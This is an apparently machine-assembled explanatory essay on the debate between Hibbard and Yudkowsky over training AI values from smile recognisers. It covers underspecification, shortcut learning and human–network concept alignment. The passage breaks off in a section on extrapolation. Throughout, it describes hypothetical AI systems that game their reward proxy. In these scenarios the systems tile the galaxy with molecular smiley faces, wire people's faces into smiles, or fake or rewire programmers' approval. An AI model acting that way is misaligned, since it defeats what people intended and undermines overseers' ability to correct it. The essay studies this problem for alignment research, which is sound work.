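# Why a classifier trained on ordinary smiles may misjudge novel and adversarial cases

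## The proposal to train machines on human smiles, and the objection to it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into smiling and not smiling. A training procedure can derive the sorting rule from examples that people have labelled. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using this kind of learning to give future intelligent machines their values. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and far more intelligent machines would then value whatever the simple machines identified as happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a recogniser trained on ordinary smiles might also count microscopic smiley faces as happiness, and that a powerful enough machine might then fill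 the galaxy with them.

The two men argued about this on mailing lists and in print from 2003 onwards, and others joined in. Their disagreement bears on any value-recogniser (recogniser for short), a learned model that scores inputs by how well they fit something people value. The question is how far anyone can trust its scores on inputs unlike the ones it learned from.

### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

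A smile classifier is a program that sorts photographs into smiling and not smiling. To build one, people first gather photographs and label each one. The program receives a photograph as an array of numbers recording the brightness of each pixel. It combines those numbers with a large set of adjustable internal numbers, called weights, to produce a single score, also called the logit. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a score *s* into a probability of "smile", so a score of 0 becomes 50 per cent, a score of 2 about 88 per cent and a score of 5 more than 99 per cent.

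Training begins with roughly random weights, so the first scores are useless. The procedure, called supervised learning, computes scores for a batch of labelled photographs, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the scores match the labels on almost all the training photographs. The labellers' idea of a smile affects the weights only through the labels.

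Matching the training labels is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new photographs. As Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on Hibbard's proposal, a network may have memorised the label of each training photograph without learning anything that applies to new ones. Researchers therefore set aside part of the labelled collection before training and test the finished classifier on it. If the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 held-out photographs right, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is very probably between 93 and 97 per cent.

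The held-out photographs can stand in for future ones only if both come from the process that produced the training examples. This process, called the training distribution, determines what kinds of case occur and how often. An input from a different process is out-of-distribution. A new input can still be in-distribution, as every held-out photograph is. For a program trained on studio portraits of adults, next week's portraits from the same studio are in-distribution, while security-camera stills, cartoons and carved masks are out-of-distribution. The program will compute a score for a carved mask, as it does for any array of the right size, but the held-out test gives no assurance about that score. Yudkowsky stresses that even a slight difference in context removes the statistical guarantee. The classifier may still judge masks correctly, but any confidence that it will has to come from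 somewhere other than the test.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He wanted to know how people could live safely alongside them. The best-known answer at the time was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws were hopeless for this purpose because they are ambiguous, applying them takes judgement, and a superintelligent machine bound by them might look for loopholes like a superintelligent lawyer.

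Hibbard proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and numerical rewards make it more likely to repeat the ones that earned them. On his account, animals learn this way from built-in values such as eating and avoiding pain, and a designer who chooses a machine's built-in values shapes everything it goes on to learn. He chose human happiness as the value. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour positively and unhappiness negatively. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and take those predictions as values too.

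Hibbard saw ways for this to go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded when unhappy people died, so he warned against reducing its values to one such number and took as his model a mother who values each child and attends to the one in need. He also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest. These precautions all concern what a machine should do with its information about who is happy. He treated recognising happiness as the easy part, writing in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* that learning to do so "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines.

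### Mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected to the recognition step. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers an early version of his argument in a message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that valued happiness as expressed in faces, voices and body language could satisfy that value with a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of tiny machined mannequins. He argued that the machine would appear to work while it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

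Hibbard answered that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world in which happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, meaningful work and friends. Babies start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich attachment to a particular mother. He wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

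The best-remembered example came three years later, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He quoted Hibbard's two steps and imagined a neural network, a classifier built from many simple connected units, that had learned to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If a superintelligence had that network hard-wired as its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The published chapter, in the passages that Richard Loosemore quotes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, treats this as a real possibility. The system would appear to work during development and bring catastrophe once it had become smarter than its programmers.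 The smiley faces are molecular because, if each one brings reward, making them as small as possible brings the most reward from a given amount of matter.

### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard responded on the SL4 mailing list, where futurists discussed advanced AI. His first message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), complained that Yudkowsky had tied his idea to a cautionary tale about an army neural network that learned to spot cloudy weather instead of tanks. Hibbard said he had never proposed using such networks. He argued that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any human, so Yudkowsky should not have assumed one that failed at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". In a public statement, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario was contradictory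 because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

That charge has force if the machine accepts smiley faces because its perception is poor, since a system able to rearrange a galaxy would no longer make such a mistake. Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces. That is also true, provided that someone thinks to include smiley faces among the negative examples, but the dispute is about cases nobody thought of.

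Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard's word "discrimination" covers two different tasks. A program can tell two images apart by comparing only their pixels. To classify an image as a positive or negative instance of "smile", it also needs the concept the labellers had in mind, which the images don't contain. In his second reply, dated 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell molecular smiley faces from human smiles, but denied that it would therefore classify them as its makers wanted.

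*Magical Categories* gives a toy case in which the training data are three smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. After the system matures, it encounters a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. Two rules fit all the training labels equally well, but one classifies only the fourth smile as positive, while the other also includes the smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard found the second rule absurd because Hibbard was consulting his own wishes about what the machine should do. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

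More computing power would not obviously help. Yudkowsky had written on 6 June that a network the size of a galaxy, given the army's photographs, would have learned the same wrong rule. The outcome looks stupid only when compared with the programmers' intentions, and the machine has no separate copy of those. As he put it, "The AI *is* the code"; it has no separate part that checks the code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing.

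The same message contains an argument about timing. Suppose the machine keeps learning from human reactions, so that a frown at the first molecular smiley face could teach it that smiley faces do not count as smiles. An early system cannot manufacture these faces, so its trainers cannot teach it that lesson. By the time it can, the vast number of smiley faces that already score as smiles outweighs the frowns. This argument depends on an abrupt gain in power. If the system made a few smiley faces years before it could make trillions, its trainers would have a chance to correct it.

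Shane Legg, who had worked with Marcus Hutter on a formal measure of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, argued Hibbard's side in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, too shallow to reflect the intention behind it. But he held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it was "not that stupid" and would never do so because it had failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

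Yudkowsky replied that the issue was again classification. The smile of a person with half their face burned off also differs from an ordinary smile. A superintelligence would know that the case was unusual, but this would not tell it whether the case was positive or negative. Deeper abstraction does not single out one answer either, because an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. Finally, he used Legg's argument against Hibbard's proposal to reinforce behaviour with smiling faces. If a superintelligence never confuses smiling faces with happiness, it will go on pursuing the faces.

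Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He wrote that people rely every day on broad agreement about what counts as what, and that they agree well enough to understand one another. He accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the machine must "classify in the same way humans do", and argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to do so if its learning of classifications is rewarded for agreement with humans. He noted that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. This is a persuasive account of what an intelligent system could learn, but it depends on rewarding agreement with humans. The designers still have to give the machine some way to recognise that agreement.

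### Letting human agreement update the recogniser

By then Hibbard had revised the design. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard (2004) still allowed that supervised learning could produce a fixed recogniser of humans and their happiness, but he thought it safer to let the recogniser keep learning because machines would be changing the world. He described two interacting sets of processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, with reinforcement from "agreement from the currently recognized set of humans". The second would learn how to act in the world, with reinforcement from happiness as the recogniser currently defined it. The system would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not pursue immediate pleasure that led to later misery. It would also keep counting people as maximally unhappy after they died,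 so that it could never gain by killing unhappy people. In June 2006 Hibbard explicitly rejected hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticise this stronger version.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The machine would now earn reward through approval, which is also easy to imitate. In the passages that Hibbard reproduced, Yudkowsky gave the example of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" In the later essay, the machine mass-produces things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

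This somewhat understates the value of the amendment. Continuing feedback repairs one defect of the 2001 design, because people can label strange cases as they turn up, and for a system of modest power that may be most of what is needed. But Hibbard's wording makes the training circular, since the recogniser learns from the agreement of those it currently counts as people. If it came to classify mannequins or loudspeakers as human, their agreement would count too and would reinforce the error. The 2004 design has no independent check on who is human that could correct this.

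Hibbard's views kept changing. According to the list of writings on his page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he wrote a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* in September 2012, and that December he became a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

### Four questions in one dispute

Hibbard and Yudkowsky often answered one question with an argument about another. Their debate involved at least four questions: where the classifier's learned boundary falls, whether smiles are good evidence of happiness, what happens when a system maximises the classifier's score, and whether a system that understands the intended concept acts on it. A person can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another without contradiction.

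Whether a molecular smiley face gets a high or low score depends only on the recogniser. In a 2011 restatement that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky claimed only that we cannot assume the score would be low. Even after a million training cases, the simplest boundary around the positive examples need not exclude every smiley face that a machine could engineer. This claim is weaker than the image of a galaxy tiled with smiley faces suggests, and experiments can provide evidence about it. It also depends on there being a right answer for the recogniser to miss. People have no trouble classifying smiley faces, but new technology can produce cases on which people disagree, as they did over the treatment of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support.

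Even a perfect smile recogniser would not settle whether smiles are good evidence of happiness. Yudkowsky imagined a machine whose concept of a smile covered exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, and all would seem well. With enough power, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The recogniser would correctly classify each of those faces as smiling, but the smiles would no longer be evidence of how the people felt.

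Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that a machine rewarded for human happiness would find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which people recognise in those who are active, have love and meaningful work, and hold curious conversations. This widened the evidence from smiles to what people say and how they live, which he also counted as expressions of emotion. The change is a real improvement, because a whole life is much harder to fake than a smile. Powell replied that he would leave people's pleasure centres alone because he cared about what they say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. He did not think any patch would fix that difference.

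A recogniser's mistakes can do more harm when a machine is maximising the recogniser's score. A recogniser that wrongly approves one picture in a million does little harm if it only sorts holiday photographs, because such pictures rarely turn up, but a machine that searches for the highest score may go straight to them. Maximisation can also do harm when the recogniser makes no mistakes. In the 2011 restatement, Yudkowsky supposed that the recogniser had somehow excluded every smiley face and every nanometre-scale doll, and concluded that the machine would then convert all available matter into smiling human faces. Hibbard's rules for combining and weighting people's happiness are relevant to this problem, since they are meant to define a quantity whose maximum people would like.

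Much of what Hibbard and Legg wrote supports the view that a superintelligence would know what people mean by happiness, and Yudkowsky's answer to Legg grants this for the sake of argument. The remaining question is whether the system would act on that knowledge. To ensure that it does, Loosemore, who sides with Hibbard, proposed adding code that consults the programmers whenever a plan seems to depart from their intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but then objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine would not have to check with them before doing so. His question is fair, and the answer depends on how the check is built in. If every action requires prior approval, the machine must get the programmers' approval before rewiring them, but Yudkowsky's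 objection stands if approval is only one more quantity to maximise.

In his message of 7 June 2006, Hibbard suggested that even a machine with a hard-wired recogniser might see that people would be happier in some new physical form, notice that its recogniser would no longer count them as human, and decide to modify itself. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was predicting what he himself would do in the machine's place. Under the 2001 design, the machine would judge the proposed modification by its existing values, which come from the old recogniser.

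## Why labelled examples leave the concept open

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can assume a smiley face would score low, because a set of labels does little to determine which concept a classifier learns. *Magical Categories* supports this argument by counting the concepts that a learner could choose from.

### Counting the concepts that fit

The count is easiest to follow with images of only three pixels, each black or white. There are 2^3 = 8 such images. A concept is any division of these images into positive and negative, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts. If a trainer labels five images, eight concepts remain, one for each way of labelling the other three images. For each unlabelled image, four of these concepts classify it as positive and four as negative, so the five labels alone provide no information about the other three images.

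Yudkowsky applies this arithmetic to a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number almost 20,000 digits long. There are 2^(2^65,536) concepts, or ways to sort those images into two classes. A million labelled photographs would halve the number of concepts a million times, leaving 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). The remaining concepts would still split evenly on any photograph outside the training set.

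His argument then runs as follows:

1. An image does not contain its own label: a 256×256 image has no 65,537th bit that marks it as positive.
2. Any realistic set of labels is compatible with a vast number of concepts that disagree about other images.
3. A learner that gives an answer on a new image must therefore favour some of the compatible concepts over others. Whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias.
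4. The concept that the labellers want depends on their purposes, including purposes that made no difference to any label they gave.
5. So nothing in the training data ensures that the learner's bias will select the labellers' concept.

Yudkowsky compares the labels to a shadow that the labellers' concept casts on the training data. People who sort photographs of smiling and frowning faces never have to decide whether a smile must belong to a living person, because every smile they see does. They would give the same labels whether or not this mattered to them, so no learner could tell from the labels alone whether it did.

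The count also overstates how many concepts an actual learner could learn. A network with 25 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^800,000,000 possible settings, so it can represent at most that many concepts, a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^65,536) possible ones. If each of a million labels halved the number of settings, 2^799,000,000 would remain. But many settings compute the same concept, so this figure doesn't measure how many different concepts are left, and experiments are needed to find out.

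### Two sortings of the same objects

The toy case from *Magical Categories* is small enough to set out in full.

| Items | Training label | First sorting | Second sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | negative | negative | negative |
| A fourth smile | none | positive | positive |
| 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | negative | negative |
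| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | negative | positive |

The eleven new items can be sorted in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, all consistent with the eleven training labels. Most of these sortings are too disorderly for any sensible learner to produce, but the two that Yudkowsky describes are both orderly.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary scientific reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds not examined before that date.

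Goodman argued that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the concept is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He concluded that people rightly prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in successful predictions, a property he called entrenchment. In machine learning terms, entrenchment is an inductive bias that people largely share, but a newly initialised network has no such record.

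The smiley face is in one respect a harder case than the emerald. "Grue" strikes people as contrived, so a learner that prefers simple concepts might avoid it. But the same preference could lead the learner to count smiley faces as smiles, because "an upturned mouth" is a simpler description than "an upturned mouth on a living human face".

### A recogniser with two features

Suppose a recogniser measures only two things in a picture: the upward curvature of the mouth, *c*, and how closely the surface resembles skin, *s*. Every training picture shows a real face, so *s* is always 1. Smiling faces have *c* = 1 and should score 2, while frowning faces have *c* = 0 and should score −2.

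The rules 4*c* − *s* − 1 and 4*c* + 20*s* − 22 both achieve this. When *s* = 1, both reduce to 4*c* − 2, so no photograph of a real face can distinguish them, whether the trainers use it for training or hold it out for testing.

A molecular smiley face has an exaggerated mouth and no skin, say *c* = 3 and *s* = 0. It scores 11 on the first rule, which gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that it is a smile. It scores −10 on the second rule, which gives a probability of less than 0.01 per cent. Even without the exaggerated mouth, at *c* = 1, the smiley face scores 3 on the first rule, which is still higher than a real smile scores.

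These rules all have the form 4*c* + *ks* − (*k* + 2). For any number *k*, a rule of this form fits the training data perfectly and gives the exaggerated smiley face a score of 10 − *k*. The labels don't determine *k*, so they are compatible with any score for that face.

The training procedure has to determine *k*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that in simple models like this one, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights) starting from zero selects the perfect fit with the smallest weights, meaning the lowest sum of squares. If the constant term counts as a weight, the sum is 16 + *k*² + (*k* + 2)², which is lowest at *k* = −1. This gives the first rule, whose sum is 18, compared with 900 for the second. If the constant does not count, *k* = 0 and the smiley face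 scores 10. The recogniser accepts the smiley face in both cases. Skin never varied in the training pictures, so fitting them did not require giving it a large weight.

Adding cats and boats as negative examples does not help, because both rules already reject them. They have *c* = 0 and *s* = 0, so they score −1 on the first rule and −22 on the second. Requiring them to score exactly −2, as frowns do, makes the result worse, because *k* must then be 0 and the only rule of this form that fits gives the smiley face a score of 10.

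Negative examples with curved mouths and no skin are more useful. Labelling a carved mask with an ordinary smile (*c* = 1, *s* = 0) as negative forces *k* above 2, but the exaggerated smiley face can still score nearly 8. Labelling the exaggerated smiley face itself as negative forces *k* above 10 and solves the problem, but this requires someone to have thought of that case in advance.

The example depends on skin being constant. A large collection of photographs from the internet would include dolls, statues and cartoons, which would constrain *k* somewhat. But the same kind of ambiguity arises in practical modelling, and D'Amour and colleagues give a case with only two unknown numbers. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference,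 so growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.2 with *D* = 1. Under the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5 per cent at the peak of the second. In their simulations, the fitting procedure's starting value for *D* determined which forecast it produced.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

By 2020 researchers had found many networks that had learned a rule their makers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such rules shortcuts. They work on the training data and on held-out data from the same source but fail on data from elsewhere. Some networks, for example, recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It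 had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

Their own demonstration resembles the example of curvature and skin. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fitted these pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers varied the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the position rule.

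The result depended on the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned that shortcut. They list four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. Designers control all four to some degree, but Geirhos and colleagues add that an architecture's biases are usually hard to work out.

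More data of the same kind does not reliably remove shortcut opportunities. If cows graze on grass, a larger collection of photographs will contain more cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that these opportunities persist even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, and that some are patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Their cases are a collection of failures, so they show that networks take shortcuts but not how often.

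### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

If the labels leave the concept open, training the same network twice could produce two different concepts. D'Amour and colleagues tested this. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On held-out ImageNet photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A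 network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The networks' average accuracy on it was 25.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Although their scores were similar, two networks from the group disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, against 25 per cent of the ImageNet photographs from the same categories. A larger model, trained first on 300 million images, showed the same pattern. Thirty versions of it scored about 52 per cent on ObjectNet, and pairs of them disagreed on 25 per cent of the photographs, against 9 per cent for ImageNet.

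The networks also share errors. If two ResNets disagree on 51 per cent of photographs, they agree on 49 per cent. Each is right on only 26 per cent, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent. Part of the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is due to the random seed, and another large part to biases that all 50 networks share. Comparing several networks can therefore expose some of their mistakes, but not the ones they have in common.

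Medical and language models gave similar results. Ten retinal classifiers that differed only in the seed for their last stage of training varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual results) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. In the language test, 100 versions of the model BERT were trained with different seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. Their accuracy varied little, but how strongly they associated occupations with men or women varied widely. The correlation between those associations and the real proportion of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

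This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's premise than the count of possible concepts, because it concerns concepts that training reaches. But the result is less dramatic than his conclusion. Even with 50 chances to differ, the networks differed mostly on awkward photographs of familiar objects, and the experiments did not include anything as far from the training data as a molecular smiley face.

### The tank that probably never was

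Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about a US Army network that detected cloudy weather instead of tanks. In the story, the Army trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days. Yudkowsky had never found an original source and warned that the story might not be true.

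The story of the neural network trained to spot tanks is probably not true. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, and they disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American in some versions and Soviet in others, and sometimes they are plywood. The network learns to rely on the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

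In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, remembered attending a talk on tank recognition at about that time and suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen thinks the legend grew from Fredkin's suggestion, and notes that Kanal's group used a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness.

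Branwen also thinks that the story makes biased data look more dangerous than it is. He cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which the accuracy of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57 per cent to 36 per cent on another collection. The loss was large, but some of what the classifier had learned about cars carried over. He adds that a network trained on a thousand categories, using photographs by many people in many places, is unlikely to find one shortcut that works for all of them. This is a good reason to prefer broad training data, but it is less reassuring for a recogniser with only two categories. The pneumonia classifier is a documented example of how such a recogniser can fail.

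### Why counting proves too much

The ResNets chose the right category out of 1,000 for three in four held-out photographs. The counting argument alone would imply that such learning is impossible, because the surviving concepts split evenly on every new photograph, including the held-out ones. A classifier that treated those concepts as equally likely could only guess. The ResNets' inductive bias must therefore already fit human categories quite well, at least for ordinary photographs.

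Yudkowsky can accept this. He used the count to show that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", and successful learning confirms that. But the count is no reason to expect the bias to be wrong about smiley faces. Predicting the score requires knowing what the bias favours.

Much of the answer seems to be that training favours simple rules. Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies in which stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, favoured simple functions. They add that the most common loss function for classifiers tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This bias would explain why classifiers succeed on held-out photographs, since a rule that memorises each training image separately is extremely complicated. It would also steer networks away from concepts like "grue".

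Simplicity is much less reassuring for rare cases. The smallest-weights rule in the two-feature example is simple, yet it accepts the smiley face. Position was also a simple rule for the small network that sorted stars and moons. Which rules are simple also depends on the architecture, so the same preference for simplicity can lead to different concepts in different networks.

Nobody can yet calculate where that preference will lead. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats how design choices affect behaviour on new inputs as an open problem. It describes most current explanations of such failures in language models as "post-hoc stories" and asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted them.

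### Whether the world supplies the concepts

A more ambitious reply is that the structure of the world makes some concepts more natural than others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), set out a project in 2021 to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. For example, a box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its effects on the rest of the room depend on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectured that most of the world can be summarised this way, that human concepts largely correspond to these summaries, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at the same ones.

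If he is right, a capable learner should distinguish smiling people from smiley faces. A smiling person may go on to laugh, speak or offer help, which a smiley face will not do, so a system that predicts events needs separate concepts for the two. A system that models the world is therefore much less likely to confuse them. The argument gives less assurance about a recogniser that only learns to label still photographs, because that task never requires it to predict what happens next.

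The labels may also fit more than one natural concept. "Smiling person" and "smile shape" are both useful abstractions, and people use the second whenever they look at cartoons. A learner may have both concepts, and both fit photographs in which every smile belongs to a person. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Legg, that an apple falls under several good categories. The natural abstraction hypothesis reduces the number of candidate concepts enormously, perhaps from trillions to a handful, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will pick the intended one.

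Some researchers have looked for evidence of shared concepts inside trained networks. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that it treats as similar have similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become larger and better, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they tested it by measuring whether different models represent the same items as similar.

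Three papers from 2026 make that evidence look less straightforward. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those for randomly paired inputs, which indicate how much apparent agreement arises by chance. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On a common similarity measure, the trained models scored 0.612 and models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore came from the shared architecture, and training had made the models less alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats agreement as a collection of separate tests, such as whether two models give an item the same neighbours or the same distances from other items. It argues that the training procedure and objective determine which of these tests a pair of models passes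 reliably.

Even if machines converged with each other, that would be only indirect evidence about smiley faces, because Hibbard's proposal depends on agreement with people. The 50 ResNets often converged on the same wrong answer.

### Measured agreement between people and networks

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed recent test of that agreement in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They showed people three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out, then worked out each network's choice from its representations. Choosing at random would match the majority's answer one time in three.

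How often the networks agreed with people depended heavily on the kind of distinction. When two images came from one category and the third from a neighbouring one, classifiers trained on labelled photographs did about as well as people, and the best matched the majority 94 per cent of the time. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the networks matched the majority only 36 to 57 per cent of the time. These questions were hard for people too, with a typical individual agreeing with others 62 per cent of the time, but the weakest network was barely above chance. It placed lizards near plants and fruit that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because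 of its background colour and texture.

This result gives reason to doubt that a smile recogniser will reject smiley faces by default. The difference between a person and a drawing of a face is a broad one, between living things and artefacts, and the networks were least reliable on broad differences. Google's newer and more general multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not close the gap, performing about as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

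Muttenthaler and colleagues improved on this considerably by adjusting one network to imitate human odd-one-out choices, using it to generate judgements about many more images, and training other networks on those judgements. Agreement on the broad distinctions rose to between 66 and 69 per cent, which is higher than the agreement between individuals because the networks were compared with the majority choice. The retrained networks were also more uncertain in cases where people took longer to answer. They did better on unfamiliar data, including new varieties of known categories and natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Accuracy on those photographs rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

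Designers can therefore change a network's inductive bias, and information about how people organise concepts in general can improve how the network handles cases that nobody labelled. This supports Hibbard's optimism about learning to classify as people do, but it is far from a test on molecular smiley faces. The unfamiliar data consisted of new examples of familiar categories, and average performance over thousands of photographs can improve while the network still misclassifies a rare type of object.

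How closely a network matches human judgements of shape also depends on the layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the closest match in the final layer of convolutional networks, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images paired with text. A classifier normally computes its score from the final layer, so one built on such a transformer may use a less human-like arrangement of shapes than its middle layers contain.

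## What a neural network outputs far from its training data

Researchers cannot yet predict which concept a network will learn, but they know more about how its scores change as inputs become less like the training examples. They have proved that a common kind of network eventually becomes certain of its answers, and have also found networks whose answers move towards a noncommittal guess. The same network can do both, because an input can be far from the training data in different ways.

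### Almost every new photograph is an extrapolation

A classifier can handle new photographs well even when they do not fall between the ones it was trained on. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested whether new inputs fall between training examples, using a standard geometric definition. A classifier interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training examples and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the examples. With two measurements per example, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

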